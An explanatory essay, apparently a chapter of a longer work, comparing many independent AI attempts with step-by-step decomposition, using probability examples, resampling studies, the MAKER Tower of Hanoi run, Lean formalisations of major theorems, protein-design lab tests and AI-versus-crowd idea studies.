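A company that wants a hundred attempts at a problem normally has to find a hundred people willing to try. With AI, it can run the same model a hundred times and get different answers, because the model generates each word partly at random. It can also have the model work through a long series of tiny steps that would bore a person. The company still has to choose between taking the best of many attempts and dividing the problem into parts, but both options cost much less. An attempt may cost a few cents, so checking the results can easily become the most expensive part of the work.

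### A task with 20 steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a model does each one correctly 80% of the time. One attempt at the whole task succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. If the model makes 100 independent attempts and an evaluator always recognises a correct result, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.8²⁰)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 69%

Alternatively, the model can take the steps in order, with up to five tries at each, while the evaluator checks every try. The chance of completing all 20 steps is then

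(1 − 0.2⁵)²⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The step-by-step method takes at most 100 tries at single steps, a twentieth of the 2,000 steps in 100 whole attempts. If the model moves on as soon as a step is right, it needs about 25 tries on average. As in the golf simulation, the method keeps each success instead of needing them all in a row.

The comparison is biased toward decomposition because it assumes that someone has found the right steps and can check each one. The table shows what happens when each assumption fails on its own.

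| Assumption | 100 whole attempts | Up to five tries at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works as described | 69% | 99.4% |
| Nobody can check single steps | 69% | 1.2% |
| The evaluator accepts 1% of wrong work | 48% | 95% |
| Each step has a 1% chance of being one the model always gets wrong | 56% | 81% |
| A plan has a 30% chance of being wrong | 56% | 70% |

If nobody can check the steps, five tries at each step are no better than one, because the model has to pick among them at random. Voting can partly replace checking. If the model takes the most common of five answers at each step, and all the wrong answers agree, the chance of success is about 30%. If it keeps trying until one answer is four votes ahead, the chance is about 92%, with an average of 132 tries in total.

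An unreliable evaluator is a bigger problem for whole attempts than for single steps, because nearly all whole attempts are wrong. Out of 100 attempts, about one is right, and an evaluator that accepts 1% of wrong answers will also accept about one wrong attempt. Even with unlimited attempts, the first accepted answer would be right only 54% of the time. Single steps are usually right, so the same evaluator has far fewer wrong answers to reject.

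Repetition can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of such a mistake, neither method can succeed more than 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

The last row shows the results if each whole attempt has its own plan while the step-by-step method follows a single plan. Decomposition still does better, but by a smaller margin, and the advantage disappears if a plan has only about a one-in-four chance of being right. A seeker who has no idea how to divide a problem is therefore better off with whole attempts, provided that someone can recognise a correct answer.

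This arithmetic also leaves out an advantage of whole attempts. A model that has access to all its work may detect and correct an early mistake.

### Repeated attempts and imperfect checks

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, grows as a model makes more attempts. One of its benchmarks, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real bugs in open-source software, and the software's own tests show whether a fix works. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt.

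Extra attempts could also be cheaper than a better model. With five attempts per problem, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models are now long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on them.

The attempts were far from independent. If every fault had the same 15.9% chance of being repaired each time, five attempts at each would have repaired 58% of them, about twice the actual share. The model could repair some faults fairly easily and others hardly ever, so when one attempt failed, the next often did too.

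Most of the benefit of repeated attempts disappeared without an automatic test. On a set of mathematics problems, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved 82.9% at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried two ways to pick out the right answer, taking the most common one or using a second model trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the better method's success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. For more than half of the problems, the right answer was among the 10,000 attempts but the method didn't select it.

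Software tests are a better evaluator than a vote, but they miss some mistakes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how these missed mistakes affect repeated attempts. They had models write many programs for simple tasks, kept those that passed a basic set of tests, and then ran a much more thorough set on them. Weaker models' programs passed the basic tests and failed the thorough ones more often than stronger models' programs.

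This limits what a weak model can achieve. If a seeker keeps generating programs until one passes the basic tests, the chance that it is correct equals the share of passing programs that are correct. For several weak models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of attempts could have brought them up to GPT-4o's rate. Stroebl and colleagues also point out that researchers can't see the problem if they use the same tests to choose an answer and to grade it. Brown and colleagues did this with the software faults, so some of the 56% may be repairs that pass the tests but are wrong.

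More attempts can even make the result worse. Suppose a correct program is worth 1 to the seeker, a faulty one that slips through costs c, and an accepted program is correct with probability p. Accepting it is worthwhile on average only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

If an accepted program with a hidden fault does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, at least 80% of accepted programs must be correct to avoid net harm. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, and a larger share of the programs accepted for them is faulty. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was therefore often five or fewer, even if attempts cost nothing. It could be zero when the model was weak and a faulty program would do a lot of harm.

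Their experiments covered short programming exercises, and the effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. But the limit applies to any evaluator that sometimes accepts wrong answers. If a proof checker never accepts a wrong answer, there is no such limit, and more attempts can only help.

A seeker whose AI evaluator is unreliable might have several evaluators vote on each answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that this can make wrong answers more likely to pass if the evaluators share blind spots. For example, if each of nine evaluators has a 60% chance of accepting a particular kind of wrong answer, a majority of them will accept it 73% of the time. The paper recommends remeasuring an evaluator's error rate whenever the model that produces the answers changes.

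### A million small steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published in November 2025, describes MAKER, a system that used language models to solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER divides the task into the smallest possible subtasks, corrects errors at each one, and discards outputs that look suspicious.

Each call to the model handled a single move, so the solution could fail in over a million places. A model that is right on 99.9% of moves would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. But small steps are easy to repeat and compare, so the system could vote on every move.

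Voting on each move can make a model reliable enough for a task this long. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, there is only one wrong alternative for each move, and the system keeps asking until one move leads by k votes. The chance that the wrong move wins is about (0.01/0.99)ᵏ. With a lead of three votes, this is about one in a million, and the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is only about 34%. With a lead of four, it is about one in a hundred million, and the chance of a perfect solution is 99%. Raising the lead from three to four takes only about a third more votes.

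This calculation fails if the model's errors are not independent. If the model usually makes the same wrong move from even one position, the vote will select that move. MAKER's third part addresses this by discarding outputs whose structure suggests a higher risk of error, particularly errors that several outputs would share.

The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide. People have known how to solve it for over a century, every move has the same form, and the next player needs only a short description of the discs' positions. Ought's volunteers, by contrast, often spent most of their ten minutes trying to understand someone else's notes. MAKER is good evidence that models can carry out a very long procedure reliably, but it provides little evidence about whether they can find the procedure.

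Smaller steps aren't always better, either. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) notes that it is simple to break a problem down logically, but hard to tell which pieces a model can handle and which need to be divided further. It recommends frequently testing the model on the pieces while dividing the task.

### A proof too long for any reader

Mathematics is a much harder test of divided work, and it has an excellent evaluator. Mathematicians can formalise a proof by rewriting it in a programming language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks every logical step.

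In October 2026 Axiom Math released a formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups. A group describes the symmetries of an object, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean code.

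Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave the agents an initial blueprint, shown in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, so the agents did not have to work out from scratch how to divide the problem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) describes a division into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. About a hundred mathematicians had spent decades finding the theorems that made these divisions possible. Maskelyne's computers similarly depended on Mayer's tables of the Moon.

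But Axiom found problems in the published proofs that the project inherited. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, while another 34 were more serious. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where one step in a published argument didn't hold. The project had to take another route, which included proving a new result in group theory. Such a fault can survive when each specialist trusts the neighbouring part, and the kernel exposed it because it checks every step.

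In August 2026, Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem left more of the planning to the agents. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. The agents followed a published proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, and finished in about eleven days with 29,511 theorems.

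An agent that tries to prove a false statement wastes its time, so other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. They caught several false ones early. They also found mistakes in the plan. On the fourth day, one agent estimated that a lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one) would take a few days, but another noticed that the proof depended on a much deeper theorem, which the project expected to take months. The second agent then found a shortcut for the special case that Fermat's Last Theorem needs.

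A third project, FormaTheoria, had to decide which tasks could run at the same time. The system, from a team led by Tsinghua University, works on the same classification as Axiom. By August 2026 it had formalised four of the important theorems in about 994,000 lines of code. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), it runs independent tasks in parallel but makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This made it 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks. When it reaches a doubtful point, it stops and requests human input.

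The longest chain of results in FormaTheoria's proofs has 458 levels, each depending on the one before. If each level were right 99% of the time and nobody checked them, the whole chain would have about a 1% chance of being right. The work can be divided into such a long chain because Lean checks every step.

The kernel can't check whether a statement in Lean means what the mathematicians intended. For Fermat's Last Theorem this is a small problem, because the statement is short and uses only elementary ideas. The statement of the classification is harder to check, because it has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 individual ones. A badly written intermediate lemma matters less, because it can waste the agents' time but can't make the final theorem false.

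### Protein designs with a laboratory test

Attempts at the whole problem make more sense when nobody can check the intermediate steps but a laboratory can test the result, as in protein design. Many medicines work by binding to a particular protein in the body, and researchers look for small new proteins that will do the same. They can't easily tell from a design alone whether the protein will bind.

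In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory evidence of binding for all five targets. The company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to the intended target. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successful designs for the five targets.

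At the overall success rate of 11%, 20 independent designs have a 90% chance of including at least one that binds. But the number needed depends heavily on the target, and a seeker doesn't know in advance how hard its target is. If the 322 designs were spread evenly across the targets, about one in 64 succeeded against the hardest. At that rate, 20 designs would have a 27% chance of including one that binds, and a 90% chance would take about 150.

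The work combined whole attempts with separate steps. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, then specialised biology models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The article also notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a higher success rate of 19%, though in a separate experiment.

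Anthropic had published a similar test in August. Its Claude models chose and ran existing design programs instead of designing the proteins directly. In *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab, against 14 of 15 targets*, Vonk (2026) reports that two outside companies made and tested the designs, and that 354 of 1,320 (27%) bound. The targets and methods differed from OpenAI's, so the two rates don't show which company's models are better at design.

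In both cases the test was independent of the model, and people could use it without following the model's reasoning. But the test measured only binding. A medicine must also be stable and safe, have the right effect in the body and avoid binding to other things. Tests for these are slower and more expensive, so a seeker can't run them on hundreds of candidates.

### Whether one model can replace a crowd

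Runs of one AI model all start from the same training, so they lack the variety of backgrounds that a crowd of people brings to a problem. *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared human and AI ideas for businesses that would reduce waste and reuse resources. People submitted 125 suitable ideas to a contest, and the researchers used GPT-4 to generate others. Three hundred evaluators, who didn't know which ideas came from AI, rated a random selection. They rated the human ideas as more novel, but the AI ideas as more valuable and better overall.

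An earlier working paper, by Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2023), gives more detail. It covers 54 human ideas and 180 from GPT-4:

| | Human ideas | GPT-4 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty rating | 3.51 | 3.39 |
| Standard deviation of novelty | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Average value rating | 3.35 | 3.52 |
| Standard deviation of value | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The averages were close, but the human ideas varied more. GPT-4's ideas were 7.4 percentage points less likely than the human ideas to get the highest novelty rating from an evaluator. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they got the highest value rating, even though GPT-4's average value rating was better.

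If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the most novel of ten human ideas would be about as novel as the most novel of 80 from GPT-4. Matching the most novel of 100 human ideas would take more than 7,000 GPT-4 ideas. These are rough estimates, because the normal distribution fits badly near the top of a rating scale and the AI ideas weren't independent.

Generating ideas cheaply doesn't save much if people have to judge them all carefully. GPT-4 produced each idea in about 27 seconds for less than four cents, while the human ideas cost about $33 each, if all 310 submissions earned the $10 fee and the $1,000 prize is included. But the evaluators' pay came to about $24 for each idea they assessed. Collecting and judging ten human ideas would therefore cost about $560, and doing the same for 80 AI ideas would cost about $1,900.

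The ideas from GPT-4 were also much more alike. Boussioux and colleagues used a language model to measure how far apart the texts were in meaning. On average, two AI ideas were about half as far apart as an AI idea and a human one.

Researchers tried two ways of getting more varied ideas from GPT-4. In the first, separate runs answered the same prompt independently, like entrants in a contest. In the second, a single run produced one idea after another and was told to make each different from those before. The second method's ideas were more novel on average (3.47 compared with 3.30) and just as valuable. Their average novelty was close to that of the human ideas, but they were less likely to get the top rating.

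Little and colleagues saw the opposite with company names, where people who read earlier suggestions tended to copy them. The difference makes sense because people who work separately already have different ideas, so showing them one another's work can only make their ideas more alike. But separate runs of one model keep returning to the same few ideas, and the model can avoid those ideas only if it is shown them. So when a seeker uses AI as a crowd, independent attempts may not be the most varied.

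GPT-4 is several generations old, and the ideas came from a few simple prompts, so today's models may well do better. The evaluators were members of the public with some knowledge of the subject, not investors or engineers, and they judged descriptions of untried ideas. The experiment shows that a supply of easily generated but similar ideas is not equivalent to the ideas of a varied crowd, but it doesn't show how large the difference is with current models.

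People who enter contests are also increasingly using AI. AI News (2024) reported a survey of Wazoku's solvers in which 46% had used generative AI for their ideas in the past year, and 22% had used it for at least half of their submissions. If many solvers ask the same few models for help, a contest with hundreds of entrants may contain far fewer independent attempts.

### What an overseer can check

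Repeated attempts give an overseer a set of finished answers. Someone who can't solve the problem can still use them if there is a good final test, as there was with the proteins. Without one, choosing the most common answer is risky. In the mathematics experiment, that answer would have been wrong more than half the time. Disagreement between attempts is a useful sign of uncertainty, but attempts may agree only because they all made the same mistake.

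Decomposition gives the overseer steps to inspect, but there may be far too many to check. Someone reading one line of Axiom's code every second, eight hours a day, would need about 1,500 working days to finish. Checking a random sample helps very little when one mistake can ruin the result. If one of MAKER's million moves were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 moves would have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

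An overseer of the Fermat project can leave all of this checking to a program. The overseer only has to understand the statement of the theorem and trust the software that checks the proof, which includes two checkers written independently of Lean. Few problems outside mathematics allow this. A model that plans a company's strategy can divide the work into hundreds of readable steps, but no program can check whether each step is right, and a manager who reads them all may still miss a false assumption they share.

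### Using both methods

The step-by-step method in the 20-step example already uses best-of-many at each step. A seeker can also use it for the plan. Suppose again that each plan has a 70% chance of being right, and the model carries out three independent plans with up to five tries at each step. If a final test can recognise success, the chance that at least one plan works is

1 − (1 − 0.7 × 0.994)³ ≈ 97%

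This takes at most 300 tries at single steps. Making 100 whole attempts would take 2,000 steps and succeed 56% of the time. The final test is essential, because a wrong plan can pass every check on its steps. The plans must also be really different, but three plans from the same model may share a false assumption. It might help to ask the model to avoid its earlier plans, as Boussioux and colleagues did with ideas.

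Another combination is to divide a problem and let anyone attempt the parts. The public formal mathematics project *unsorry* lists statements that still need proofs. AI agents based on models from several companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each take an open statement and try to prove it, and Lean's kernel checks whether the proof is correct. This resembles broadcast search, except that evaluating an attempt takes almost no resources and a bad attempt does no harm.

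The results can also help with later problems. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* turned an algebraic geometry reference work of about 7,500 pages into 16 million lines of Lean that other people and agents can use in new proofs. A proven lemma remains useful even if the project that needed it fails, whereas a contest's losing entries usually disappear.

Failed attempts can be useful too, if the next solver can see them. FormaTheoria records routes that didn't work so that it won't try them again. InnoCentive's solvers couldn't see each other's failures because they were rivals working in secret. A seeker that runs all the attempts on its own models can give them a record of every earlier failure before each new attempt.
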